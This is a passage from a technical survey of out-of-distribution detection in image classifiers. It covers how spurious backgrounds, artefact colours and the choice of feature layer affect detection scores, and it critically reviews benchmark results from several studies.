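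A score can outperform a probe, because the probe covers only linear rules and its result depends on how well training went. On Cars3D, with features from CSI, a method that learns from unlabelled pictures, nearest neighbours detected unfamiliar car models with an AUROC of 91.7%, while the probe reached 86.5%. A probe can also do well by chance when there are many features and few examples. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark of OOD detection for models that predict the properties of materials, therefore tests its linear probe against 100 versions with permuted labels in each setting.

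A probe can also succeed by finding a difference that doesn't matter for the task. Across the 264 settings in *MOOD*, the increase in the model's prediction error from ID to OOD materials accounted for only 12% of the variation in the linear probe's AUROC, and for 38% in the settings that the benchmark labels as degraded. One of Balachandran's image tests compares CIFAR-10 with STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes. A probe on the features of either CIFAR-10 network separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 100%. Since the classes mostly overlap, the probe must have relied largely on other differences between the two sets of photographs.

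## Experiments that change the background or add an artefact

A probe shows whether features separate two sets of images, but not which part of the images allows the separation. To find out, researchers can edit or select the images. They control how often a background appears with a class, or add a mark unrelated to the class.

### Birds on matching backgrounds

Ming and colleagues used Waterbirds, with its pasted backgrounds, to control how well the scenery predicts the class. They set a number $r$, which is both the share of waterbirds shown on water and the share of landbirds shown on land:

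$$r = P(\text{water}\mid\text{waterbird}) = P(\text{land}\mid\text{landbird})$$

At $r=0.5$ the background carries no information about the class. At $r=0.9$ a network could classify 90% of the training images correctly from the background alone.

They trained ResNet-18 networks at three values of $r$ and tested them on two kinds of OOD input. Spurious OOD inputs have a background familiar from training but none of the features that identify the known classes. These were photographs of land and water scenes. Non-spurious OOD inputs share neither the background nor the object with the training data, and came from SVHN and two sets of scene photographs, LSUN and iSUN. The table gives the FPR95 of the energy score, averaged over four runs and, for non-spurious inputs, over the three datasets.

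| $r$ | Spurious OOD | Non-spurious OOD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.89% | 19.20% |
| 0.7 | 74.22% | 37.35% |
| 0.9 | 74.39% | 51.32% |

At $r=0.7$ the detector wrongly accepted twice as large a share of the spurious inputs as of the others. The effect of $r$ is less clear. For spurious inputs, the error rate rose between $r=0.5$ and $r=0.7$ by about as much as the standard deviation between runs, which was 12 to 13 points, and it barely rose further at $r=0.9$. The error rate for non-spurious inputs rose more, although those images don't share the training backgrounds, so a strong correlation seems to harm detection in general. Even at $r=0.5$, where the background is useless for classification, the detector accepted three times as large a share of the spurious inputs as of the others, so a familiar background can evidently make an image hard to reject without predicting its class.

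These networks tend to assign an empty scene to the class that shares its background because of how a classifier combines evidence. If the two classes are equally common, and bird and background are independent within each class, the log-odds of "waterbird" are the sum of a bird term and a background term. Water contributes $\log\frac{r}{1-r}$, which is 0 at $r=0.5$, 0.85 at $r=0.7$ and 2.20 at $r=0.9$. When a photograph of a lake contains no evidence about a bird, the background term determines the class.

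An ideal classifier would give that lake a waterbird probability of only 70% at $r=0.7$, low enough for a softmax score to distinguish it from a confident prediction on a real bird. High confidence on empty scenes therefore suggests that the network relies on the background more than the data justify, or that it detects bird-like features in the scenery.

Ming and colleagues prove that such confidence is possible in a linear model with Gaussian features. Let $z_e$ be the environmental features, $\mathbf{p}$ a direction among them, $\beta$ a positive constant and $\eta$ the frequency of class 1. For an OOD input whose other features favour neither class,

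$$P(y=1\mid x) = \sigma\!\left(2\beta\,\mathbf{p}^\top z_e + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With equally common classes and $\beta=1$, a background value of $\mathbf{p}^\top z_e = 1.5$ gives a probability of 95%, and larger values bring it as close to 100% as one likes. The theorem applies even to a classifier whose weights are optimal in every training environment. If there are no more environments than environmental features, and their means are linearly independent, some direction in the background has the same relation to the class in all of them. Training for a rule that holds across environments can therefore leave the background in the rule. The proof establishes that such OOD inputs exist but not how common they are.

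In the CelebA experiment, the irrelevant property was gender. The network classified hair as grey or not grey. In the training set, 82.9% of the grey-haired people were men, and the same share of the others were women. Bald men served as spurious OOD inputs. The energy score accepted 71.3% of them as in-distribution, compared with 13.9% of the scenes and house numbers, and the network classified 86.5% of them as grey-haired. But the images of bald men also resemble the training images in showing faces and in photographic style, so gender cannot explain the whole difference. Reducing $r$ from about 0.8 to 0.7 lowered the FPR95 by only about one percentage point, to 70.2%.

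In an experiment on ColorMNIST, a network learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones on four background colours, and the OOD inputs were other digits on the same colours. FPR95 was 5.4% when each digit appeared equally often on every colour. It rose to 30.5% when 90% of the zeros were on two of the colours and 90% of the ones were on the other two. The OOD inputs were of the same kind in both cases, so the correlation between digit and colour in the training set probably caused the increase.

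Feature-based scores helped mainly with non-spurious inputs. On Waterbirds at $r=0.7$, switching from the maximum softmax probability to Mahalanobis distance reduced FPR95 from 47.5% to 0.8% for non-spurious inputs, but only from 74.7% to 69.4% for spurious ones. For Mahalanobis distance, the researchers used OOD examples to help combine features from all layers of the network.

### Training without the correlation

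If the classifier's reliance on the background causes the failure, training it to ignore the background should improve detection. Ming and colleagues tried five training methods designed to help classifiers work in new environments. On Waterbirds at $r=0.7$, the energy score's AUROC on spurious inputs was 81.1% to 82.9% with these methods, compared with 81.0% with ordinary training.

In 2023 Zhang and Ranganath, in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, obtained a larger gain by reweighting the training images. They call a property such as the background a nuisance, $z$, and give each image of class $y$ the weight

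$$w = \frac{p(y)}{p(y\mid z)}$$

If both classes and both backgrounds are equally common and $r=0.7$, a waterbird on water gets a weight of $0.5/0.7=0.71$ and one on land gets $0.5/0.3=1.67$. In the weighted data, half of the waterbirds are on water, so the background no longer predicts the class. Reweighting raised the energy score's AUROC on spurious inputs from 82.1% to 86.9%, with standard errors of about 1.6 points. For scores based on the classifier's outputs, detection of non-spurious inputs stayed the same or improved.

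Zhang and Ranganath attribute the earlier failure partly to how the training environments were defined. If one contains only water backgrounds and the other only land, good predictions in one do not constrain what the classifier does in the other. Some of the methods also force the features to carry no information about the background, which removes information about the bird as well when the two are strongly correlated.

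Reweighting changes what the classifier relies on, but background information can remain in the features and affect a distance score. For Mahalanobis distance, Zhang and Ranganath added a penalty on the mutual information between the nuisance and the combination of features and label, calculated on the reweighted data. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero if they are independent. The penalty generally improved detection of spurious inputs, except on their version of ColorMNIST and on CelebA at $r=0.9$, where results varied widely between runs. Because shared background cannot help distinguish these inputs from ID images, the gain supports the claim that irrelevant features obscure the useful ones. However, the penalty did not remove all the background information.

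The method builds on an algorithm that Puli (2021) introduced to improve classification in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. One test of that algorithm was to predict pneumonia from chest X-rays, with patches outside the lungs as the nuisance. Both methods require someone to identify the nuisance in advance, but not always to label it for each image. On Waterbirds, Zhang and Ranganath got similar results when they used the outer border of each picture in place of its background label. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* instead addresses unknown correlations by adjusting a network's class prototypes after training.

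### Ink on skin photographs

A detector may also need to flag a change that looks irrelevant to the class. Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a lesion or place a colour chart beside it. Neither mark changes the diagnosis, but a classifier trained without such marks may become unreliable when they appear. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy fell by 20 points on photographs with purple ink and by 9 points on those with black ink. They argue that a detector should flag such images even when the predicted label is right, because the mark may hide evidence needed for the prediction.

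In one study, an artefact was usually easier to detect when it resembled the region of interest, the part of the image that the classifier needs for its task. In skin images, this region is the lesion, which is reddish-brown on average. The study is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

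The researchers labelled 11,355 images by artefact colour and tested 40 detection methods in 3,795 settings on 7 benchmarks. For the skin tests, they trained networks to classify lesions as malignant or benign on ISIC images that contained no ink, rulers or colour charts. They measured the RGB distance between each artefact's average colour and the lesions' average colour. Red ink and red, orange or yellow charts counted as similar to the lesions. The table gives AUROCs for ResNet-18, averaged over 25 trained networks.

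| Score | Red ink | Green, purple or black ink | Similar charts | Dissimilar charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 85.7% | 70.1% | 91.3% | 90.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 63.6% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| Maximum softmax | 69.8% | 68.7% | 57.5% | 55.4% |

Mahalanobis distance did better than the softmax score on red ink but worse on the other inks. Anthony and colleagues report that its AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink, but don't specify whether the difference is relative or in percentage points. Across the two real ISIC benchmarks, methods based on hidden features dropped by an average of 7.1 points when the artefact was dissimilar, compared with 1.5 points for methods based on the output or penultimate layer. The second group's AUROCs had less room to fall, since many were already below 65% on charts.

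The large difference for ink depends on very few images. Only 22 photographs had red ink and no other colour, compared with 839 for black and 1,481 for purple. Training 25 networks shows how much the result varies between networks but does not make the 22 photographs more representative. The colour groups of charts each contained roughly a thousand images, and the Mahalanobis score's AUROC differed by only 1.3 points across them. Black ink might also be hard to detect because dark hair is common in skin photographs, but that would not explain why green ink, which also had 22 photographs, was harder to detect than red.

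The AUROCs also reflect favourable conditions, because the researchers used OOD images to choose the best setting, including the layer, for each type of artefact. At some layers, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black ink.

Tests on factory parts from the MVTec dataset add little evidence. The differences were often larger, but each colour group had only 6 to 12 images. For metal nuts, the paper's colour measurements class blue ink as similar (a distance of 40.9) and black as dissimilar (45.1), but the captions to its results swap these labels.

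### Recoloured charts and darkened hearts

Photographs with red charts may differ from those with black charts in other ways, such as the clinic that took them. To rule this out, Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts in the same photographs while preserving their texture. When they turned red, orange and yellow charts black, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell from 96.7% to 93.8%. When they gave the other charts the average colour of a lesion, it rose from 95.4% to 96.1%. Both changes were in the predicted direction.

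Editing an image can also affect a score in other ways. One method scores an image by what remains of its features after removing their main directions. Its AUROC was about 93% on real charts of either colour group, but only 69.9% on charts recoloured to resemble lesions and 67.2% on charts recoloured black. Editing therefore affected this method's AUROC far more than colour similarity did.

Anthony and colleagues ran an experiment with chest X-rays that changed the region of interest but kept the artefacts the same. They trained one set of networks to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears as a bright region, and a second set on copies of the images in which they had darkened only the heart. The OOD inputs were X-rays with an added square covering 1% of the image, and they varied the square's brightness from −3 to +3.

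When the training images had unaltered hearts, the Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better, and its AUROC dropped by an average of 6.31% from the brightest squares to the darkest. When the hearts were darkened, it detected dark squares better, and the AUROC dropped by 4.28% from the darkest to the brightest. This reversal is the study's strongest evidence that the training images causally affect detection. It is weaker evidence that the classifier's focus on the heart matters, because darkening the heart also changes the overall brightness of the training set. Darkening an equally large region that does not affect the diagnosis would separate the two explanations.

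Some results also suggest that the classifier's focus is not necessary for the effect. Deep SVDD and Foreign Patch Interpolation, two detectors trained separately without lesion labels, showed similar drops for dissimilar colours. Features that a classifier learned for telling malignant lesions from benign ones cannot have caused the drops in these detectors.

### Colour in high-variance directions

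To look for a mechanism, Anthony and colleagues averaged the features of a layer over the image and computed their principal components. For each component $v_k$ they measured how well it separates images with similar artefacts from images with dissimilar ones:

$$I_k = \max(A_k,\, 1-A_k)$$

Here $A_k$ is the AUROC for separating the two groups by their position along $v_k$. It is 0.5 if the component does not distinguish the colours and 1 if it separates them perfectly. In an early layer of ResNet-18, $I_k$ had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the variance of the training data along the component. Colour differences therefore tend to lie along high-variance directions, though with many exceptions.

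Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance of features in the training data. If colour varies widely in that data, the distance can discount a large colour change that looks irrelevant but that users want flagged. This is the opposite of the problem where background features dominate the score.

Variance weighting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Nearest-neighbour distance does not divide by variance, yet its AUROC fell by 15.6 points between red and other inks, a larger drop than for Mahalanobis distance. The measure $I_k$ also shows only that a component separates the colours, not which colour lies farther from the training data.

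### Colour jitter and projection

Anthony and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was colour jitter, which randomly changes the brightness, contrast and saturation of training images so that the network sees more varied colours. The second was to remove the directions most sensitive to colour from the features of a trained network. They took the five components with the largest $I_k$, put them in the columns of a matrix $U$, and projected each feature vector $F$ onto the remaining space:

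$$F_\perp = (I - UU^\top)F$$

They identified these components using photographs with colour charts and then tested the projection on photographs with ink. The table gives the Mahalanobis score's AUROC for ResNet-18.

| Treatment | Red ink | Other ink |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 63.6% |
| Light jitter | 85.6% | 70.9% |
| Heavy jitter | 87.3% | 75.2% |
| Projection | 77.5% | 75.8% |

Jitter improved the Mahalanobis score on all inks but left a gap of 12 to 15 points. Its effect depended on the score and the architecture. In a vision transformer, light jitter reduced the gap for the Mahalanobis score from 10.1 to 5.4 points. In ResNet-18, heavy jitter lowered the softmax score's AUROC from 69.8% to 58.4% on red ink but raised it from 68.7% to 71.7% on other inks, reversing the usual order. Heavy jitter also reduced the classifier's accuracy on ID images by 5.5 points.

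Projection nearly closed the gap without retraining the network. It raised the AUROC of FeatureNorm, a score based on the size of the features, from 52.9% to 74.5% on dissimilar ink and barely changed it on red ink. But it lowered the AUROC of another score, XOOD-M, from 80.8% to 68.5% on red ink and from 63.9% to 61.0% on the other inks. The number of directions removed is also critical. Removing ten instead of five lowered the Mahalanobis score's AUROC to 53.7% on red ink and 59.4% on other inks.

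Finding the directions requires OOD images labelled by colour, and the choice of five directions relied on results for the same kind of artefact as the final test. The charts and the ink also appear in the same kind of photograph, so the test doesn't show whether the directions would help with an unrelated artefact, such as a blurred lens.

The gain from projection is surprisingly large if the only problem is that Mahalanobis distance gives colour too little weight, because removing the colour directions reduces their weight to zero. The layer used for the variance analysis has 64 features. In the toy model of Reiss and colleagues, discarding five uninformative directions out of 64 would raise an AUROC of 63.6% by less than a point. One possible explanation for the larger gain is that images with dissimilar ink lie unusually close to the class means along the removed directions, which makes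 them look more typical than they should.

### How closely the tests resemble ordinary photographs

Familiar backgrounds are common in practice. Zhang and Ranganath point out that a factory camera photographs defective and working products in the same place, so a new defect may not come with a new background. The strength of the correlation in Waterbirds is more artificial, because the experimenters chose $r$ and applied it equally to both classes. Zhang and Ranganath also found that results on Waterbirds depend on the random seed used to generate the dataset, so a single version gives an unreliable estimate.

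Waterbirds has only two classes, which probably exaggerates the softmax confidence that a background alone can produce. In a dataset with many forest animals, a forest would raise the logits for all of them and spread the softmax probability among them. The energy score would not benefit in the same way, because it increases as more logits rise. The empty scenes in Waterbirds also contain no unfamiliar object, whereas a fox in a forest has a head, fur and legs that could make it look more or less like a known class. ColorMNIST does test new objects on familiar backgrounds, but its digits and plain colours are much simpler than photographs.

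The ink and charts in the ISIC photographs are real, and the images show what a deployed skin classifier might receive. Most lesions have similar colours, however, so an average colour describes them reasonably well, whereas cars or birds vary too much for a single colour to represent the region of interest. Anthony and colleagues also excluded foundation models such as CLIP, whose training data may already contain these images or similar artefacts, so their results cover only networks trained specifically for the task.

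## Layer-by-layer comparisons of early, intermediate and late features

In the ink experiments, the advantage of red ink over other colours disappeared at some layers. On ordinary benchmarks, late features are usually safer for detecting new classes that resemble the training data, while early and intermediate features often do better on noise, blur and other changes in appearance. This pattern varies between networks, and the last layer isn't always the best of the late ones.

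In 2019, researchers built a detector on the output of a single early layer. In 2022, others fitted a separate detector to each layer and found that the first layers caught simple textures while the last layers caught objects. Later experiments cover more kinds of network, but in several of them, researchers chose the best layer by its results on OOD data, which a user would not have.

### How features shrink with depth

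CLIP is a network trained to match images with their captions. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) compared the features in each layer of a twelve-layer CLIP with words for different kinds of concept. Words for colours and textures matched most often in layers 2 to 5, and words for objects and activities in layers 9 to 12. The pattern was similar across eight datasets.

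Training also reduces how much the features vary. Late in training, a classifier pulls the features of each class towards a single point, an effect called neural collapse. If ten classes collapsed completely, a layer of 512 features would vary in at most nine dimensions, because ten points span no more than nine. Hossain, Islam Bhuian and colleagues (2026) point out in *MM++* that the collapse improves classification but can place OOD inputs near the known classes. An OOD image whose features fall between the class means is easy to detect, because the features of known images stay close to those means, but no score computed from that layer can detect an OOD image whose features fall exactly on a class mean.

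The toy model of Reiss and colleagues shows both effects. With 100 attributes, one of them shifted by three standard deviations in OOD inputs, Euclidean distance detects 16% of those inputs at a 5% false positive rate. If later layers shrink the other 99 attributes to a tenth of their size, the detection rate rises to 85%, the same as with the shifted attribute alone. If they shrink the shifted attribute instead, the rate falls to 5%, which is chance. A classifier tends to shrink attributes that don't help separate its classes. Later layers therefore improve detection when OOD inputs differ from the training data in the attributes that separate the classes, and worsen it when they differ in other attributes.

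Mahalanobis distance would detect 16% in all three cases, because dividing by the variance cancels the rescaling. But it cannot recover an attribute that the network has discarded, as may have happened with the dogs in Li and colleagues' classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks.

### Adding up all the layers

A detector can avoid choosing a layer by using all of them. The Mahalanobis ensemble, which goes back to the 2018 work of Lee and colleagues, computes a Mahalanobis score $S_l$ at each of several layers and adds the scores with weights $w_l$:

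$$S_{\text{ens}}(x) = \sum_l w_l\, S_l(x)$$

Its success depends heavily on the OOD data. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2025) lists AUROCs for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The ensemble's figures come from OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark. Places365 contains scene photographs, and the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

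| OOD data | Mahalanobis ensemble | Energy score from logits |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| SVHN | 77.4% | 91.8% |
| Places365 | 66.6% | 89.3% |
| Textures | 52.5% | 89.5% |
| Near-OOD average | 60.4% | 87.6% |

The ensemble detects handwritten digits almost perfectly but does little better than chance on textures and on new classes that resemble the known ones. The texture result is surprising because early layers respond to texture. Evidently, a distance based on texture-sensitive features does not necessarily separate unfamiliar textures from familiar objects.

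Swamping could explain the poor near-OOD result. Suppose the score from a late layer differs between ID and near-OOD images by two standard deviations on average, which gives an AUROC of 92%. Adding four early-layer scores with the same spread but no difference between the two groups lowers the AUROC to 74%, if all the scores vary independently. White digits on black might lie twenty standard deviations from the ID images in an early layer, so they would still stand out after the addition. Guglielmo and Masana suggest another cause, that hidden features do not follow the Gaussian distributions the method assumes. The benchmark figures don't distinguish between the two explanations.

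A milder version of this trade-off appears between the penultimate layer and the logits. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) reports results for ResNet-18 networks on the same benchmark, averaged over three runs. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the maximum softmax probability, computed from the logits, had an FPR95 of 54.8% on near-OOD data and 58.7% on far-OOD data, compared with 61.2% and 53.7% for the nearest-neighbour score, computed from the penultimate layer. With ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes, the softmax score again did better on near-OOD data (54.8% against 60.2%) and nearest neighbours did better on far-OOD data (27.3% against 35.4%). With CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours did better on both. The two scores also use different formulas, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the layer.

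### Testing one layer at a time

Guglielmo and Masana isolated the effect of depth more directly by applying the same formula to every layer. They computed the energy score from each hidden layer's activations, treating them as logits, and then picked the layer with the highest AUROC on the OOD data being tested. They call this the best hidden layer and use it only for analysis, because finding it requires data labelled as OOD.

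Some of the best layers gave OOD images higher scores than ID images. Guglielmo and Masana reversed the score for these layers, so an AUROC of 10% counted as 90%. Training raises the logit of the correct class, which is a reason to expect high logit scores on familiar images, but an ordinary classification loss does nothing comparable for a hidden layer. The energy score depends mostly on the strongest activations, and an unfamiliar image with sharp contrasts might well produce stronger ones than a training image. Someone without OOD data would have to guess both which layer to use and whether to reverse its score.

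The table shows how many AUROC points the best hidden layer gained or lost relative to the logits, for four ID datasets. The ResNet is a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-18 for the other three.

| Network | OOD data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Near | +2.7 | −9.3 | +4.2 | +3.2 |
| ResNet | Far | +4.8 | +6.3 | −14.7 | +0.3 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | Near | −10.0 | −3.3 | +3.8 | +20.1 |
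| EfficientNet-B7 | Far | +0.8 | +12.9 | +6.5 | +12.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | Near | −11.5 | −7.4 | −7.5 | +11.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | Far | +2.2 | +10.8 | −2.1 | +9.7 |

The hidden layer outperformed the logits in ten of the twelve far-OOD comparisons but in only six of the twelve near-OOD ones, even with the layer and sign chosen in hindsight. The gains were largest where the logits did badly. On near-OOD data, the logits of EfficientNet-B7 had an AUROC of 65.2% with ImageNet as ID data and 97.4% with CIFAR-10. A large gain can therefore reflect a weak baseline as much as a good hidden layer. In the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the best layers for detecting new classes tended to be near the end of the network.

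Guglielmo and Masana got a clearer result with corrupted images, using CIFAR-10 photographs as ID data and copies with 19 kinds of corruption as OOD data. The best hidden layer beat the logits on all 19. The AUROC rose from 56.5% to 83.0% for changes in brightness, from 71.3% to 96.7% for fog and from 84.4% to 99.7% for Gaussian noise. On average, several layers throughout the network beat the logits, including some of the first. The corruptions leave the objects unchanged, so this is direct evidence that low-level information can help detection. However, a user who wants alarms only for new classes would count these detections as errors.

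Meza De la Jara and colleagues found less benefit from single layers. They tested seven families of vision networks, with ImageNet as ID data and iNaturalist, Textures and the scene datasets SUN and Places as OOD data. Three families (CLIP, SigLIP 2 and the Perception Encoder) learn from images paired with text, three (DINOv2, MAE and MoCo v3) learn from unlabelled images, and the last consists of vision transformers trained on labelled images. The researchers passed each intermediate layer's features through the network's own final stage, without training anything new. For classifiers, this stage is the last linear layer, and the score is the maximum softmax probability.

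For CLIP and similar networks, the final stage maps the image features into a space shared with text. The text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name into a vector $T_k$ for each class $k$. With $I_l(x)$ for the mapped features of layer $l$ and a scaling constant $\tau$, the score is a softmax over cosine similarities, called maximum concept matching:

$$S_l(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{\cos(I_l(x),\,T_k)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(I_l(x),\,T_j)/\tau}}$$

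Most of the networks had their highest AUROC and lowest FPR95 at the final layer. Intermediate layers did better only occasionally; layer 3 of DINOv2, for example, had a lower FPR95. But training fitted the final stage only to the last layer, so this stage could miss a useful difference in an early layer. The result therefore reflects the scoring method as well as what the layers contain.

The same method gave a different result on medical images. Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026), in *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, applied it to UniMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. Early layers did best on microscope images of tumour tissue, and middle layers on brain MRI scans. Rai and colleagues attribute the difference to the importance of fine texture in tissue and of anatomical structure in the brain.

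The comparison averages near-OOD and far-OOD results, and the final layer was a very weak baseline for brain scans. Its AUROC was 55.2% on near-OOD data and 8.6% on far-OOD data, an average of about 32%, so even a layer that performed at chance would have beaten it. The tissue result is stronger because the final layer averaged about 67% there.

Detecting unknown objects within an image is another reason to look at layers before the last. In *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025) studied road scenes, where a detector must mark an animal or a box on the road without marking the road itself. They cut objects out of ordinary photographs, pasted them into street scenes, and trained a small classifier to distinguish the features of the pasted objects from those of the original scene. The features came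 from a frozen 24-layer DINOv2 network, which produces a separate feature vector for each patch of 14 by 14 pixels.

Hölle and colleagues compared layers 1, 6, 12, 16, 21 and 24 on validation images with real unknown objects. Layers 16 and 21 gave better results than the earlier layers and the last one. The researchers' explanation is that the early layers lack abstraction, while layers 16 and 21 combine it with spatial detail. Because the classifier was trained on example outliers, the comparison resembles one between linear probes, and a distance fitted only to ID data might rank the layers differently.

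### Combining a few layers

Although single intermediate layers rarely beat the last one in their experiments, Meza De la Jara and colleagues got better results by combining layers. They averaged the scores of a set of layers $C$ that always included the last:

$$S_C(x) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{l\in C} S_l(x)$$

They tried all possible sets of layers of each size, and well-chosen sets of three to six layers gave the largest gains. CLIP improved consistently, MAE and MoCo v3 improved moderately, and vision transformers trained on labels hardly changed. In some larger networks, adding more layers raised the FPR95. They chose the best set of each size using results on the OOD data, so these gains are an upper limit on what a user could expect.

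Averaging helps most when the layers agree on ID images but make different errors on OOD images. In CLIP, distant layers had less similar features than in networks trained on labels, yet many of them still predicted the same class. In the other networks, the features were more redundant or the predictions changed abruptly with depth. Meza De la Jara and colleagues attribute CLIP's larger gains to this combination of dissimilar features and matching predictions. The comparison between networks fits their explanation, but they did not vary layer similarity while holding the rest of the network fixed.

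To choose a set without OOD data, they computed $S_C$ for unlabelled ID images and sorted the values into the bins of a histogram. With $p_b$ for the share of images in bin $b$, the entropy of the histogram is

$$H(C) = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b$$

They selected the set with the lowest entropy, meaning the one whose scores fall into the fewest bins. The table gives FPR95 for a CLIP ViT-B/16 model with ImageNet as ID data.

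| OOD data | Last layer | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.7% | 16.0% |
| SUN | 37.4% | 45.6% |
| Places | 43.7% | 35.7% |
| Textures | 57.3% | 25.5% |
| Average | 42.3% | 30.7% |

Detection of textures improved most, as expected if the earlier layers add low-level information, but detection on SUN got worse by eight points. These main results for this model do not match what Meza De la Jara and colleagues state elsewhere, that the largest gains occur on SUN and Places because early layers retain cues about layout and background. Even a gain on scene photographs would not show that background information helps to detect an unfamiliar object in a familiar place.

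The gain also varied with the network and the score. The average FPR95 fell from 45.6% to 29.0% for the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP and from 45.2% to 41.6% for a ResNet version, but only from 37.2% to 37.1% for the larger ViT-L/14. In another test on ViT-B/16, combining layers lowered FPR95 by 11.6 points with maximum concept matching and by 0.6 points with the energy score.

Intermediate features can help with near-OOD data as well as with far-OOD inputs and changes in appearance. With ImageNet as ID data, combining CLIP's layers raised the AUROC from 73.5% to 81.0% on NINCO and from 62.7% to 70.4% on SSB-Hard, another set of similar but new classes. However, the average FPR95 on the two sets was still 74.8%, so the detector accepted most images from the new classes as ID.

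Guglielmo and Masana had less success combining layers. They put the energy scores of all layers into one vector per image and measured its distance from the training images' vectors. With nearest-neighbour distance, the AUROC was 85.1% on near-OOD data and 89.0% on far-OOD data, compared with 87.6% and 91.2% for the logits alone. Mahalanobis distance detected MNIST, SVHN and textures better than the logits did, but its AUROC on near-OOD data was only 66.5%.

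They then trained a network with a loss that separated the energies of ID images from those of outliers at every convolutional layer. On CIFAR-10, this raised the far-OOD AUROC to 98.5%, compared with 90.4% for the best hidden layer of an ordinary network, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 78.2%. On four of the 19 corruptions, the new network did worse than an ordinary network's logits. The ImageNet outliers differed in content from the ID images, and learning to detect them evidently did not prepare the network for every change in appearance.

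### How well the selection rules work

Low entropy does not guarantee good detection. A score that gave every image the value 0.5 would have the lowest possible entropy and an AUROC of 50%. The histogram includes only ID images, so its entropy cannot show whether OOD images score differently. Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that sets with lower entropy tended to have lower FPR95 in CLIP, which supports the rule as a heuristic. They also report that random selection performed similarly on average but varied much more, which suggests that the rule mainly helps to avoid bad sets.

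The best layers also depend on the ID data. Only four sets of layers were among both the 50 best for ImageNet and the 50 best for Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 object classes. A set that works for one application therefore can't simply be reused for another.

With little ID data, the result can depend on the number of bins. Rai and colleagues applied the rule to fewer than 1,000 brain scans, and AUROC varied by up to 19.3% as they changed the number of bins from 4 to 64. They stabilised the choice by averaging the entropy over histograms with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins. The table gives the resulting AUROCs for two medical versions of CLIP, using at most four layers including the last.

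| Images and network | Near-OOD, last layer | Near-OOD, selected layers | Far-OOD, last layer | Far-OOD, selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, UniMedCLIP | 50.5% | 54.6% | 84.3% | 97.4% |
| Tissue, BioMedCLIP | 52.7% | 36.4% | 46.3% | 99.5% |
| Brain, UniMedCLIP | 55.2% | 100.0% | 8.6% | 99.2% |
| Brain, BioMedCLIP | 90.4% | 97.3% | 49.0% | 100.0% |

For tissue, the far-OOD data were images of loose cells, and the near-OOD data were tissue from other cancers, other species or other equipment. The selected layers detected the loose cells almost perfectly but did little better than chance, or much worse, on the other tissue. The Mahalanobis ensemble showed the same trade-off between digits and new classes. For brain scans, the ID images were MRI scans and the near-OOD images were CT scans. These differ more in imaging technology than in what they show, so the near-perfect results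 are weak evidence of how well the layers would detect unfamiliar anatomy.

Hossain and colleagues select layers by how sharply the features lose dimensions. They scale each feature vector to length one and compute the covariance of the features around their class means. For layer $l$ with $D_l$ features, let $\bar\lambda_i$ be the share of the variance along direction $i$. The entropy of these shares and its fall per feature from one layer to the next are

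$$H_l = -\sum_i \bar\lambda_i \ln \bar\lambda_i, \qquad \Delta_l = \frac{H_{l-1}}{D_{l-1}} - \frac{H_l}{D_l}$$

If the variance is spread evenly over $m$ directions, the entropy $H_l$ equals $\ln m$. In a network with 768 features per layer, spreading the variance evenly over 100 directions instead of 768 lowers the entropy from 6.64 to 4.61. The method joins the features of the intermediate layers with the largest positive $\Delta_l$ to those of the penultimate layer and computes one Mahalanobis distance for the combined vector. This distance can detect an image whose early and late features are each normal but unusual in combination, which a sum of separate distances would miss.

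Hossain and colleagues divide entropy by the number of features to compare layers of different width, but this doesn't fully correct for width. A layer that spreads its variance evenly over 192 features has an entropy of 0.027 per feature, while one that does the same with 384 features has 0.015. The value drops even though the features vary in twice as many directions. Vision transformers avoid this problem because all their layers have the same width, whereas many convolutional networks widen with depth.

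The main tests used the penultimate layer and one intermediate layer of a vision transformer. The ID data were ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have far fewer images than others. The table compares the AUROCs with those of Mahalanobis++, which applies the same scaling and distance to the penultimate layer alone.

| OOD data | Difference from ID data | Penultimate layer | Two layers |
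|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Corruption | 74.9% | 84.4% |
| ImageNet-ES | Image degradation | 73.5% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet-R | Artistic style | 87.2% | 88.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs of known classes | 59.5% | 60.8% |
| NINCO | New classes | 90.4% | 91.3% |
| OpenImage-O | New classes | 95.8% | 96.4% |

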